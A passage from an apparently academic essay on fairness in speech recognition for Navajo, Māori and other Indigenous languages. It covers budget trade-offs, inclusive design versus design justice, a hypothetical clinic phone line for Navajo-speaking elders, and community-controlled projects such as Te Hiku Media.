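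A recognizer does not commit testimonial injustice either, because it does not judge whether the speaker is honest or competent. But people may commit it when they rely on the machine's output. The relatives who told a grandmother that she must be giving Siri the wrong commands trusted the phone over her. This was testimonial injustice if they doubted her because she was old, but an innocent mistake if they just assumed that phones work. The same uncertainty applies to the California court employee who told someone "you don't make sense" after an app had garbled that person's words.

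Hermeneutical injustice better describes the self-blame that can follow. The Navajo speaker in Tucson who always asked "what am I doing wrong" may have lacked the explanation that recognizers make more errors for some groups than for others. Users rarely see error rates for people who talk as they do. Still, the speaker may have lacked information rather than a concept, and also suspected that the failures were not their fault.

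Speakers of Navajo and other minority languages get less of a useful service than other people, or none. This is simpler to explain as distributive injustice than as epistemic injustice, and Fricker kept the two separate. Whether a particular gap is unjust depends on how a developer ought to divide limited money.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a company has $10 million to spend on speech recognition and is considering two projects. All the numbers in this example are invented. The first would improve English recognition for 50 million people who each make 1,000 requests a year, raising the number of successful requests per person from 950 to 951. The second would build a Navajo recognizer for 30,000 people who cannot use the English one. They would also each make 1,000 requests a year, of which 800 would succeed.

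| | Better English | First support for Navajo |
|---|---|---|
| People helped | 50,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Successful requests per person | from 950 to 951 | from 0 to 800 |
| Extra successful requests | 50 million | 24 million |
| Gain when weighted towards the worst off | 811,000 | 849,000 |
| People left with fewer than 500 successes | 30,000 | 0 |

If the goal is to maximize total benefit, the company should improve English, because that produces about twice as many extra successes. But counting successes this way values every request equally, so someone's first successful call to a clinic counts no more than another person's 951st request, which might be to play a song.

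Giving priority to the worst off means counting a gain for more when the person has less to begin with. One way is to score each person by the square root of their successful requests:

Better English: 50,000,000 × (√951 − √950) ≈ 811,000

First support for Navajo: 30,000 × (√800 − √0) ≈ 849,000

The Navajo project now comes out slightly ahead, but it would fall behind if the English project helped more than about 52 million people. Under a stricter version, which always requires helping the worst off first, the company would choose Navajo no matter how many English speakers there were.

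A minimum entitlement gives the same answer more directly. If everyone should have at least 500 successful requests, only the Navajo project achieves it. But the cost per person is higher for languages with fewer speakers. The Navajo recognizer costs about $333 for each person it helps, while a recognizer with the same total price that helped 500 speakers of a smaller language would cost $20,000 per person. Human interpreters might then be a better use of the money, especially if the entitlement is to reach a clinic rather than to own a working assistant.

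A third project may do better than either of these on both measures. If the same budget raised successful requests from 800 to 900 per person for a million people whose varieties of English the software recognizes poorly, it would produce 100 million extra successes and a weighted gain of about 1.7 million, but it would still leave the Navajo speakers with nothing.

The order in which a company supports languages matters less if it eventually supports Navajo. But a company that chose its work each year by total benefit could keep finding small improvements to make to English and never support Navajo.

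### Who owes the remedy

Who owes Navajo speakers support depends on why they deserve it. If the reason is the boarding schools, the federal government owes it, because it set up those schools long before Apple or Amazon existed. It could pay for teachers, recordings or, if Diné communities wanted one, a speech recognizer.

A claim to equal access is a claim against whoever controls the service, and it is stronger where people have no alternative. Nobody has to buy a home speaker, but a caller to a benefits office that has replaced its clerks with an automated line cannot go elsewhere. In that case the office is responsible, along with the company that supplied the software. Nee and colleagues point out that language software already produces records of court hearings and helps analyze job interviews, which people cannot easily avoid either.

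Governments could also require companies to support particular languages. Patten and Kymlicka note that most states regulate private language use to some degree, and that language rules for product labels are standard. A French law of 1994 required 40 percent of the songs on FM radio to be in French. But building a recognizer costs much more than translating a label, and a company that had to support dozens of small languages might withdraw its product. A government could reduce that risk by limiting the rule to essential services and accepting a human interpreter as an alternative.

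Companies may owe something even if they have done nothing wrong. They can sell an English product to Navajo speakers because those customers, or their parents and grandparents, learned English, often under compulsion. If Van Parijs's rule that people should pay in proportion to their benefit applied to companies, they would have a reason to share the cost of Navajo speech technology with the government. But he applies the rule to language communities rather than firms, and a company's benefit from a century of English schooling would be very hard to calculate.

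## Inclusive design and design justice applied to voice systems

A clinic or company that accepts a duty to serve Navajo speakers still has to decide what to build and whom to put in charge. In inclusive design, designers identify the people a product excludes and design with them. Practitioners of design justice ask who benefits from a design, whom it harms and who decides, and they have the people most affected lead the work.

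### Exclusion as a mismatch

Inclusive design grew out of work on disability. Microsoft's *Inclusive 101*, an introduction for designers, contrasts two definitions of disability from the World Health Organization. The 1980 definition described it as a person's inability to do something in the normal way, while the newer one describes it as an interaction between a person's body and the society they live in. Under the newer definition, if a man in a wheelchair cannot get into a library, the steps are part of the reason, and the library can replace them with a ramp.

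Kat Holmes, who worked on inclusive design at Microsoft until 2017, calls this kind of bad fit a mismatch, and in *Mismatch* (2018) she describes mismatches as the building blocks of exclusion. Some of her examples involve language, such as a menu the customer can't read, or a payment screen that works only for people who read English, see well and have a credit card. On this account, the Navajo speaker in Tucson who always asked "what am I doing wrong" was looking for the fault only in their own behavior and not in the system's design.

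Holmes presents inclusion as a source of innovation and growth. She writes that expecting it to win because it is right is "the fastest way to undermine its progress".

Microsoft's method has three principles. The first, "recognize exclusion", is that designers who treat their own abilities as the baseline will make things that suit people like themselves. The second, "learn from diversity", is that designers should study how people cope with products that fit them badly. For a voice assistant, that would include users who put on a "white voice" or hand the phone to a grandchild.

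The third principle is "solve for one, extend to many". Designers start with one person's need and look for others who share it. Captions began as a service for people who are hard of hearing, but they also help travellers in noisy airports and children learning to read. Microsoft estimates that 26,000 Americans lose an arm or hand each year. Also counting people with arm injuries and parents holding babies, it estimates that more than 20 million people could use a one-handed device.

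Microsoft's *Inclusive*, the 2016 version of the manual, sets out these wider groups in a chart called the Persona Spectrum.

| Ability | Permanent limit | Temporary limit | Situational limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the hands | Having only one arm | An injured arm | Caring for a new baby |
| Sight | Blindness | A cataract | Distraction while driving |
| Hearing | Deafness | An infected ear | Working behind a bar |
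| Speech | Being unable to speak | Laryngitis | A "heavy accent" |

The last entry treats an accent as a limitation of the speaker, like a sore throat. This contradicts the manual's definition, which places the difficulty in the interaction between speaker and listener. People who share a Navajo accent understand one another, but a recognizer trained on other voices may misrecognize their speech. Calling an accent "heavy" also assumes that some other accent is the standard. An accent isn't situational either, because it stays with the speaker in every setting, unlike the limitation of a parent who is holding a baby.

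### Treviranus and people at the edge

Jutta Treviranus, who founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, takes a broader view of inclusive design. The centre's *What is inclusive design?* lists language and culture alongside ability, gender and age.

Treviranus developed her approach while working with people who depend on technology to communicate. Some were children who learned a form of Morse code in kindergarten because they could reliably control only one movement. In the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design, Part Two*, she writes that rigorous research often led to worse designs for such people, because larger datasets pulled the design further towards the average user. Developers of speech recognizers face the same problem when they try to lower an average word error rate, because a small group's errors barely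 affect the average.

Her remedy is to make these "edge users" full members of the design team from the beginning, rather than subjects of research or testers of a finished product. In each round, the team asks "who is still missing?" and expands the design to meet more needs.

Treviranus also rejects the idea of one best design for everybody. A building has to have the same door for all its visitors, but software can give each person a different interface. However, the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design, Part One* warns against building a separate product for an excluded group, because it will cost more, need its own maintenance and soon stop working with everything else. A Navajo phone line on its own number could stop working with a clinic's other systems if the clinic upgraded its main line and forgot the Navajo one.

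This flexibility is easier to provide for some needs than for others. A program that can show text in one size can easily show it in ten, but a speech recognizer built for English cannot offer Navajo as another setting until somebody has recorded and transcribed Navajo speech.

### Design justice and the matrix of domination

Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* (2020) treats design as a way of distributing benefits and burdens. A design can burden people who are already disadvantaged even if its makers meant no harm, so Costanza-Chock judges designs by their results. The book credits its main ideas to the Design Justice Network, a community of designers and organizers that published the current version of its ten principles in 2018.

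The book borrows the term "matrix of domination" from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins to describe how race, class, gender, disability and other sources of advantage work together, so that most people gain from some and lose from others. For example, two elders might both speak only Navajo. One is a man in Farmington with a good phone and a daughter who drives him to appointments. The other is a woman with poor hearing who lives an hour from the clinic and has no reliable signal. A Navajo phone line might solve most of his problem but very little of hers, and a designer who considered only language would miss that difference.

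Costanza-Chock wants developers to test systems on groups defined by combinations of characteristics. The argument comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who described a failed discrimination case against General Motors. The company had hired white women and Black men, so the court did not recognize the discrimination that Black women faced. Similarly, a speech recognizer could have acceptable error rates for women overall and for Navajo speakers overall while failing older Navajo-speaking women.

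Costanza-Chock's book uses the default language of a website as an example. If an American site opens in English, more people who speak only Spanish will leave. If it first asks everyone to choose a language, more of them will stay, but some English speakers will leave because of the extra click. Either choice favours some users, and Costanza-Chock wants designers to admit this and decide openly. A site that has driven away its Spanish speakers will later test new menus on the English speakers who remain, and English will appear to work best. A company makes the same mistake if it judges demand for Navajo by the requests its English assistant receives.

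Under the Design Justice Network's principles, designers should act as facilitators rather than experts, put a design's effect on a community before their own intentions, and work towards "community-led and -controlled outcomes". They should also look for what already works before proposing anything new.

The Network turned these ideas into questions at a 2019 workshop on Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company that planned a high-tech neighbourhood in Toronto. According to AIGA Eye on Design, participants asked "Who benefits? Who is harmed? Who participates?" Sidewalk Labs later withdrew, and the article credits a local campaign against it, though the company may have had other reasons. For a voice system, the principle of community control adds the question of who owns the recordings and the software.

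### Where the two approaches part

Microsoft describes its inclusive design toolkit as "made to work within an existing design process". The company chooses the project, invites excluded people to contribute and owns what they make together. Those contributors may get a better product, and the company gets a larger market. Advocates of design justice object to this arrangement even when the product is good. Costanza-Chock argues that the people most affected should lead the work and own its results.

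Treviranus takes a position somewhere between the two. She wants excluded people to guide the design and help plan the process, and she rejects charity because it leaves the giver in control. But her framework is mainly about how to design well, and she recommends it to governments and businesses without asking them to hand over ownership.

Inclusive design and design justice differ most over systems that may do harm by working well. For example, some prisons in the United States use speech recognition to monitor inmates' phone calls. Microsoft's inclusive design principles would help a team find the callers whose speech the software gets wrong, but they give no reason to leave those errors uncorrected. Design justice does, because better recognition could make those callers easier to monitor. Costanza-Chock argues that designers should sometimes refuse to build a system.

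Refusing to build a voice service also has drawbacks. If designers refuse to build one in Navajo for a clinic, the existing English line stays in place, and elders who cannot use it are no better off. Whether designers should refuse therefore depends on what people will have instead.

### Markl's questions about speech datasets

*Mind the data gap(s)* (Markl, 2022) presents a design justice exercise for people who make or reuse speech datasets. The exercise also draws on *Data Feminism*, a 2020 book by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. Before starting, developers ask whether anyone should build the technology. They then look for gaps in the recordings and their documentation, work out whom the gaps could harm, ask why they exist, and imagine how someone could have made the dataset differently.

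Markl applies the questions to the English part of Common Voice as it stood in 2021, when it had 2,015 hours of checked speech from more than 75,000 people. Few of them were from Africa or Asia, and only 15 percent gave an age under 19 or over 50. An earlier version had helped train Mozilla's speech recognizer DeepSpeech, which made more errors for speakers of African American English. Nobody could have predicted this from the documentation, because it did not show how many such speakers had taken part.

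The likely reasons are that online volunteering attracts people with free time and good equipment, and that having them read sentences aloud saves the cost of transcription. Markl suggests local campaigns in which communities help choose how the recordings are used. Mozilla could also require contributors to describe their background, but this would collect more private information and might put some people off.

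The other example is Switchboard-2, a collection of phone calls between strangers from the late 1990s. Most of the speakers were American university students, and their average age was about 24. The collectors did not record the speakers' race. The US Department of Defense paid for the collection for research on recognizing who is speaking. Developers now use parts of it to test how well software transcribes conversation, which the speakers probably did not expect.

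The exercise needs only a dataset's documentation and can reveal what an error rate leaves out. It cannot measure how many more errors a gap causes, and some of the answers to "why" are informed guesses. Markl answered the questions alone, from documents. By the standards of design justice, the people missing from a dataset should help answer these questions, and Markl recommends involving those people at the start of any new collection.

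### A clinic phone line for Navajo-speaking elders

In this invented example, a clinic near Shiprock gets 200 calls a day, 40 of them from elders who would rather speak Navajo. Its automated line asks callers in English why they are calling and connects them to appointments, the pharmacy or a nurse. Many of the elders hang up or get a relative to call. A software company has offered to build a Navajo version.

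#### Choosing the problem

An inclusive design team would notice that the line excludes these elders and would probably start by asking how to add Navajo to it. A design justice team would start by asking the elders what they want from the clinic and how they manage now. The elders might explain that they call a Navajo-speaking nurse at her desk, which works well except when she is on holiday.

A bilingual receptionist could handle these calls without speech recognition. If each of the 40 calls lasts five minutes, they take 200 minutes a day, so one receptionist could answer them all with time to spare. At night, callers could leave messages in Navajo for the receptionist to hear in the morning, and urgent calls could go straight to a person.

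Inclusive designers could reach the same answer, because calling the nurse is the kind of adaptation that Microsoft tells them to study. But the software company wants to sell a speech recognizer, and its usual process would only let the elders advise against one, whereas design justice would let them reject it.

Navajo-speaking patients might decide they want an automated line as well as a receptionist, so that they can renew prescriptions at any hour and without discussing their health with a neighbour who works at the front desk.

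#### Recruitment and pay

Holmes uses the term "exclusion expert" for someone who knows from experience how a product shuts people out. For this line, the experts are elders who have given up on the English version, including some who cannot read. The clinic should not recruit through a university, even though students are easy to reach, because most fluent Navajo speakers are over 40. Makers of speech datasets commonly screen out people who mix languages or have speech or hearing difficulties. The clinic should accept them, partly because elders who have had a stroke may need it most.

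Inclusive design would put these elders on the design team, while design justice would have them, or a body they trust, choose the team and control the budget.

Everyone who contributes should be paid, including people who only attend meetings. Suppose 40 elders each receive $100 to record 15 minutes of speech, for a total of ten hours and $4,000. If each hour of speech took 50 hours to transcribe, as it can for a newly documented language, transcription at $30 an hour would cost another $15,000. Navajo's established spelling should make the work faster, but a budget that covered only the speakers would still leave out most of the labour.

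Even elders who are willing to give voice samples have not agreed to every use of them, so the clinic has to ask about each use separately.

#### Recording and spelling

The clinic may already have thousands of recorded calls, which would make the best training data, but patients who called about their health did not agree to train a company's software. The team could instead ask elders to act out calls with invented names and illnesses. The elders would not have to read aloud, and the data would not include patients' private medical information.

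Someone should explain the project in spoken Navajo, including what will happen if a speaker later changes their mind. The clinic can delete a recording, but that does not remove its influence from a recognizer already trained on it. The developers would have to retrain the recognizer without that recording, so the contract should say when they will do so and who will pay.

Elders also need the power to change technical limits, such as the one-second limit that forced an odd-sounding phrase into the 12-word Navajo experiment. If elders normally greet the clinic and explain who they are before saying what they need, the software should allow time for that.

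The transcribers can use the established spelling, but they still have to decide whether to write the words people say or replace them with one preferred form. Keeping both Navajo words for "pants", for example, makes the recognizer more useful across the Navajo Nation. The elders never see the spelling when they use the line, but they need the system to recognize both words.

#### Testing

The elders should decide what counts as success. Word error rate is a poor measure here, because one wrong word could send a caller with chest pain to the pharmacy. A better test is how often callers reach the right place, with urgent calls counted separately.

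If the team measures errors in the text, its scoring rules must suit Navajo. In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) deleted all punctuation before scoring except the apostrophe, which they kept because it matters in Dutch. A Navajo test would also need to keep the apostrophe.

Testing combinations of characteristics, as Costanza-Chock recommends, quickly leaves few people in each group. If 48 elders make test calls and the team sorts them by gender, two age groups and three regions, each of the 12 groups has only four people. Four people, which is also the number of Yakama speakers in the word-list study, are too few for a reliable error rate. The team can still listen to every failed call and look for a pattern.

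Rare but dangerous failures are harder still to rule out. If a test of n calls produces no such failure, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible failure rate at about:

3 / n

After 60 urgent test calls without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 5 percent. About 300 such calls without a mistake would lower that limit to 1 percent. Until then, the line should not classify calls as urgent or not on its own.

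The team also has to repeat the tests whenever the company updates its software. Zhang and colleagues tested nine speech recognizers, from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and found that updates did not always improve results for different groups of Dutch speakers or narrow the gaps between them.

#### A person to talk to

Both approaches would let callers reach a Navajo-speaking person at any point by pressing a key or saying one word, without first failing several times. The clinic should also offer Navajo at the start of the call. If the extra greeting takes three seconds, the 160 other callers will wait a combined eight minutes longer each day. That delay matters, but much less than losing calls from people who do not understand the first question.

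Putting Navajo on the main number also avoids a separate product, which Treviranus expects would be neglected. But the clinic must not use the software to justify cutting the receptionist's hours, because the elders would then have helped build a replacement for the service they liked best.

#### Ownership and stopping

The software company will probably want to keep the recordings and use them in other products, which Microsoft's principles do not forbid. Under design justice, the elders or a Navajo institution would control the recordings and license them to the company only for this phone line. Some Indigenous organizations already use similar arrangements.

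An open licence like Common Voice's would be generous but would give up control, because anybody may use those recordings for any purpose. Switchboard-2 was first used to identify speakers and later to test transcription. The elders' recordings could undergo the reverse change and help someone identify them by voice. The Design Justice Network's principles leave some room for judgement, since they call for both sharing tools "with our communities" and community control.

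Before the line opens, the contract should state who can close it and on what grounds. The grounds might include a wrongly routed emergency, the sale of the software company, or a police request for recordings. The elders should also be able to close the line because they dislike it. Otherwise the clinic, having spent the money, will be tempted to keep it open whatever the elders think.

### Cost, authority and the burden of taking part

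Treviranus acknowledges that designing with edge users takes "a little longer initially" but argues that it saves money later, because the result needs fewer repairs and support calls and less training. She bases this on her centre's 25 years of projects and gives no figures. Her argument is plausible for an ordinary website, where adding accessibility later is expensive, but less certain for a clinic phone line that serves 40 callers a day and requires the clinic to pay for recordings, legal advice and months of meetings.

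Delay also harms the people the project is for, since elders who need a doctor this winter cannot wait for a perfect process. The clinic can avoid much of this harm by hiring the receptionist first and designing the software afterwards.

Deciding who speaks for the elders is harder. Markl notes that members of a language community may disagree about whether they want their language in technology at all. A committee tends to attract people with spare time, transport and confidence in meetings, who may have the least trouble with the clinic. The Navajo Nation's government has a democratic claim to decide about the language, but its officials may never have used the phone line. Costanza-Chock acknowledges a related tension in writing a book alone while claiming to pass on the knowledge of a movement.

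Dividing the decisions can help. The Nation could set rules for who may hold recordings, the clinic's Navajo-speaking patients could decide how the line works, and each person would keep the right to refuse to be recorded. If patients voted five to three to open the line, the five could not consent to recordings on behalf of the other three. People would still disagree, and a minority may still have to live with a service it opposed.

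Participating in design also takes work. Treviranus describes "consultation fatigue" among people whom organizations repeatedly invite as token representatives, often after making the important decisions. She adds that many communities, including Indigenous ones, have good reason to distrust researchers. Relatively few people can both speak Navajo fluently and write it well, and many projects will want the same ones. At the highest estimate, transcribing ten hours of speech would take one of them about three months of full-time work. If that person is a teacher, a school loses that time to the clinic's project.

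Paying elders to take part is fairer, but it does not give them more time. To keep control without constant meetings, they could set a few conditions at the start, appoint someone they trust to handle the details, and retain a veto. This would take less of their time than a series of workshops where they are consulted on everything but cannot make the final decisions.

### A solution for one language

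The principle "Solve for one, extend to many" works less well for languages than for disabilities. In Microsoft's interview *Designing alongside excluded communities with Mismatch.design Founder Kat Holmes*, Holmes explains that the principle suits disability because everyone's abilities change. People gain abilities as they grow up, lose them with age, and lose some temporarily in a noisy room. Kerb ramps built for wheelchair users in Berkeley, California, therefore also help people with suitcases or pushchairs. But most people will never need to use a device in Navajo, even temporarily. A Navajo recognizer helps Navajo speakers and learners, but its knowledge of Navajo words does not help someone who speaks Hungarian.

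Other features of the clinic's phone line would also help many other callers. A quick route to a person helps anyone with an urgent problem, and spoken instructions help people who cannot read in any language. Software that waits through a long greeting would suit many older English speakers. Holmes also describes a blind Italian countess who had to dictate her letters until a friend built her an early typewriter, which let her write in private. A Navajo elder who has to describe her symptoms through a grandson has a similar need for privacy.

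But if a company funds a project only when the solution also helps other people, it will build these features and leave out Navajo. The case for Navajo recognition then has to rest on what the company or clinic owes Navajo speakers. Treviranus's version is better suited to this problem because its goal is to fit each person and it does not require every solution to have a large second market, though it does not specify who will pay.

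### Whether either approach builds better systems

No published trial appears to compare voice systems built by inclusive design or design justice with similar systems built in the usual way. The evidence is mostly success stories. Captions, kerb ramps and the typewriter show that a design for a few people can help many, but people tell these stories because the designs succeeded. The stories do not show how often such projects fail, or whether another method would have produced something as good.

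A fair trial would be difficult because researchers would need several clinics with similar patients and budgets, and would have to assign a design method to each at random. They could then compare how many elders reached the right department, how many hung up and how long the service stayed in use. Even then, the clinics that involved more elders might do better simply because they had collected more recordings, so every clinic would need the same amount of recorded speech.

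A disappointing result would do more to weaken the arguments of Holmes and Treviranus, because they present inclusion partly as a route to better products. Costanza-Chock also expects people with direct experience to have ideas that outsiders would miss, and a trial could test that. The claim to ownership doesn't depend on such a test. If a company and a group of elders built equally accurate recognizers, the elders would still have a reason to prefer their own, because they could switch it off.

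## Speech technology built and controlled by Indigenous communities

A few Indigenous organizations have the same kind of power over speech technology as the fictional elders who could close their clinic's phone line. One of the best documented is Te Hiku Media in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. It started as a Māori radio station in 1990 and belongs to five iwi, or tribes.

### Three hundred hours of Māori in ten days

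Te Hiku wanted a speech recognizer so it could use its own archive. By 2017 it had digitized thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. It began a project called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori") to automate the transcription, with money from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund and help from a local company, Dragonfly Data Science.

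The archive lacked the transcripts needed to train a speech recognizer, so Te Hiku asked people to read phrases aloud. Staff first explained the project to elders and invited them to record at the station. In NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Keoni Mahelona, who leads Te Hiku's technical work, explains that the archive contained voices like the elders'. But inviting elders brought in too little speech, and the project also needed recordings from children, middle-aged people and learners.

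Te Hiku then held a competition, offering $5,000 to the community group that submitted the most recordings. It contacted every Māori group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing about 310 hours of speech. Participants read roughly 80 phrases each on average, but one educator, Te Mihinga Komen, read 4,000.

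The prize cannot explain this turnout, since it came to about $16 per hour of speech and only one group could win it. In *Chicken-and-egg problem*, helentodd (2022) quotes Komen on Te Hiku's promise: "We look after it, but you still own your audio". A company offering the same prize might have collected much less, but nobody has tested this. Te Hiku's nearly thirty years of local broadcasting may also have helped.

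### Accuracy in Māori

*Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) describes the result as the first automatic speech recognizer for Māori. It used Mozilla's DeepSpeech, and Te Hiku used it on the archive. Te Hiku has since moved to the newer Conformer design and expanded its training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 percent.

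More data probably accounts for much, but not all, of that improvement. If the rule that OpenAI's researchers found across languages held for Māori alone, 12.5 times as much speech would cut the WER by a factor of about 1.9 (the fourth root of 12.5), to around 14 percent. The new design and careful selection of recordings may explain the rest.

Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) repeats Te Hiku's best-known accuracy figures, 92 percent for Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English. If accuracy means 100 percent minus the word error rate, the system makes more than twice as many errors on mixed speech as on Māori alone. RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024) uses the 92 percent figure loosely, applying it to tools that transcribe Māori, give feedback on pronunciation and turn text into speech, although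 no single measure of accuracy would suit all three.

Te Hiku's score is not comparable with Whisper's much higher word error rate of 38.5 percent for Māori, because Te Hiku built its own test set with sentences that its language specialists had checked.

### A better score and a broken dialect

Te Hiku requires more than a lower word error rate to release a new version. Three or four engineers study the scores, two or three data and language specialists read the transcripts, and then they all meet to decide.

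Leoni and colleagues describe a speech recognizer that lost text whenever a second person began to speak. The specialists prepared an hour of test audio from radio news segments, each with a presenter and two interview clips. The engineers then joined recordings of different people end to end to give the model more changes of speaker to learn from. The retrained model handled these changes better and had a lower word error rate.

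The new version of the speech recognition model also no longer transcribed some of its intended users correctly. In Te Taitokerau, the region where Te Hiku broadcasts, native speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*. They say *hakarongo* for "listen" but spell it *whakarongo*, and earlier versions had always used that spelling. The new version transcribed *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can mark tense.

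The team refused to release a model that failed on the local pronunciation, though it would have released one that only mixed up *ko* and *kua*, because either word was grammatical in those sentences. Leoni and colleagues call handling the local pronunciation non-negotiable, since Te Hiku is accountable to the five tribes whose speech the model was getting wrong.

They suspected that the 930 hours of English they had added to improve bilingual transcription had taught the model to write every *h* sound as the letter *h*. To correct this error, they added about 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings with more regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificially combined Māori and English speech. The model could then transcribe the dialect again, and its WER fell further. Because they made both changes together, the improvement does not prove that the English caused the error.

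This is the clearest evidence from these projects that who controls a recognizer can affect how it works. A developer who looked only at the average would have released the faulty version. People who knew the dialect stopped it because they read the transcripts and could block the release. An outside company could also arrange this by employing Māori specialists and giving them a veto.

### The Kaitiakitanga licence

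Te Hiku calls its data licence *Kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship. NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku uses, explains that the licence allows the recordings to be used only for the benefit of Māori. A company that wanted to build a paid language course from them would first have to persuade Te Hiku that Māori would benefit. Common Voice's open licence has no such condition.

Te Hiku accepts similar terms when it uses other organisations' recordings. In September 2024 New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, announced that it would supply recordings for Te Hiku's language tools. Under the conditions in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), Te Hiku may not profit from its access or reuse the recordings beyond what the two have agreed, and a review will check how well the tools handle dialects and names that have gone out of use.

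In a separate speech synthesis project, Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has a synthetic Māori voice linked to a speaker named Katipa. Instead of releasing it to the public, Keegan is discussing its future with Katipa's three tribes. "Guardianship of this needs to sit with them," Keegan says, "rather than the university." The company Catalyst IT donated web hosting and computing power for a year, and the guardians will need someone to pay for them after that.

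The licence offers little protection against a company that copies Māori audio from the web without asking, because the company never agrees to it and Te Hiku can't object until it discovers the copying. In a 2023 essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Te Hiku staff asked how OpenAI had obtained more than a thousand hours of Māori speech. Some of that audio may be mislabelled English, as most of Whisper's Welsh audio was, but OpenAI has not published a list of recordings that would let others check.

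Te Hiku's objections are not only about permission. Leoni and colleagues argue that large companies' uncurated data can repeat grammatical errors and stereotypes, and that their tools may breach privacy or aid surveillance. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, also told RNZ that it was unacceptable for global technology companies to lag in Māori pronunciation. These complaints seem to conflict, since a company needs recordings of Māori speech to improve its pronunciation. A company could resolve this by paying Te Hiku for a finished pronunciation service and never receiving the recordings.

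### Three projects in North America

The projects below do quite different things, although news reports tend to describe any device that uses an Indigenous language as speaking or understanding it.

| Project | Speech it recognizes | Speech it plays | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media | Māori and English | Synthetic Māori | Transcription and pronunciation feedback |
| First Languages AI Reality | Indigenous languages, as research | Spoken lessons | Speech recognition and language courses |
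| SkoBots | English words and questions | Recorded Indigenous words | Interesting children in their language |
| Diné Bizaad app | None listed | Audio of Navajo words | Dictionary, conversion and quizzes |

Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer who used to work on Amazon's Alexa, co-founded First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR) at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. FLAIR aims to develop a method for building speech recognizers quickly from very little speech, because many of the languages it is meant for have barely a dozen elderly speakers, who cannot record for hundreds of hours.

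In *Prospects and pitfalls in using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Algonquian revitalization*, Running Wolf and Running Wolf (2024) report that the team began with Makah and Kwak'wala, from the Pacific Northwest, and wanted to offer the method to speakers of Algonquian languages next. Mila's *First Languages AI Reality* names a Navajo scientist, Shawn Tsosie, as the leader of the modelling work, but does not mention a Navajo speech recognizer. Conor Quinn, a linguist on the team, designs short courses that guide the collection of recordings and can also teach the language.

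FLAIR plans to publish its tools for anyone to use while the recordings stay with each community. How well the tools work is hard to judge, because Mila gives no error rates. NBCU Academy's *How Indigenous Engineers Are Using AI to Preserve Their Culture* reports that researchers are building recognizers for more than 200 languages. In an earlier stage of Running Wolf's work, described in Northeastern University's *Protecting Indigenous Languages Using Automatic Speech Recognition*, the software could recognize only single, simple words.

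Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* describes another FLAIR product, a portable "language in a box" that runs a spoken course. It also describes Danielle Boyer's SkoBot, a small robot that sits on a child's shoulder and plays recorded words in Anishinaabemowin, the language of Boyer's people. When a child asks in English, "what is bear?", software identifies the word and plays a recording of *makwa*. The article overstates this ability when it says the robot speaks "fluent Anishinaabemowin".

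In *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages* (Mills, 2026), Boyer explains that the robot plays existing audio files rather than synthesizing speech. It therefore cannot invent words, as she has seen ChatGPT do in Anishinaabemowin, though it could misrecognize a question and play the wrong file. The robot still listens for English by default, which suits the children in her classes but would exclude a grandmother who spoke only Anishinaabemowin.

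Boyer lets contributors withdraw their recordings at any time. The simple design makes this easy because deleting an audio file removes the voice completely, whereas a trained recognizer would need retraining. She does not sell SkoBots to individuals because she wants children to use them alongside lessons from people. Holden Hoy, a 12-year-old Ojibwe pupil in Michigan, worked with her to build one that answers three questions in his own voice.

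Albert Haskie, a Diné software developer, spent two years building the Diné Bizaad app with a group of Navajo employees. The app's store listing, *Dine Bizaad*, advertises more than 30,000 words, audio pronunciations, quizzes, flashcards and conversion between English and Navajo. It mentions no speech recognition, so learners apparently cannot look up a word by saying it, and English is the only interface language listed.

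DeDios reports in *Diné software developer creates language app to revitalize Navajo* that Haskie worked on the app without the Navajo Nation. He had shown it to officials several times, but he said "they just couldn't find anything to work with me". A representative of the Department of Diné Education said staff had talked with him and were open to working with people on preserving the language. So the app is Navajo-made, but the Navajo public has no formal control over it. It costs $24.99. According to *Leaving a digital footprint* in the Navajo Times, an earlier app, also called Diné Bizaad, was free because its maker, the company Native Innovation, did not want to profit from the language.

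### How little anyone has measured

The main published evidence of use is limited. Flagstaff Business News reported about 1,820 downloads of the free Navajo app in its first 11 days. Haskie's app averages 3.8 out of 5 across 13 ratings. Boyer has taught hundreds of children to build robots. None of these figures shows how many people were still using the tool a month later, or whether they had learned anything.

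Running Wolf told Smithsonian magazine that more speakers were "the sole objective". FLAIR could test whether its course serves that objective by giving it to some classes first and others a year later, then comparing how well the pupils speak. Te Hiku could run a simpler test by timing its transcribers with and without the software. Leoni and colleagues report error rates, but not the hours saved.

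Most public information about these projects comes from the projects themselves, their supporters or admiring news features, and NVIDIA has a commercial interest in promoting its software. Te Hiku's account is more convincing than most because it describes a failure in detail. Projects that ran out of money or speakers are less likely to publish anything, so the known cases probably make this kind of work look easier than it is.

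### Indigenous data sovereignty and the CARE principles

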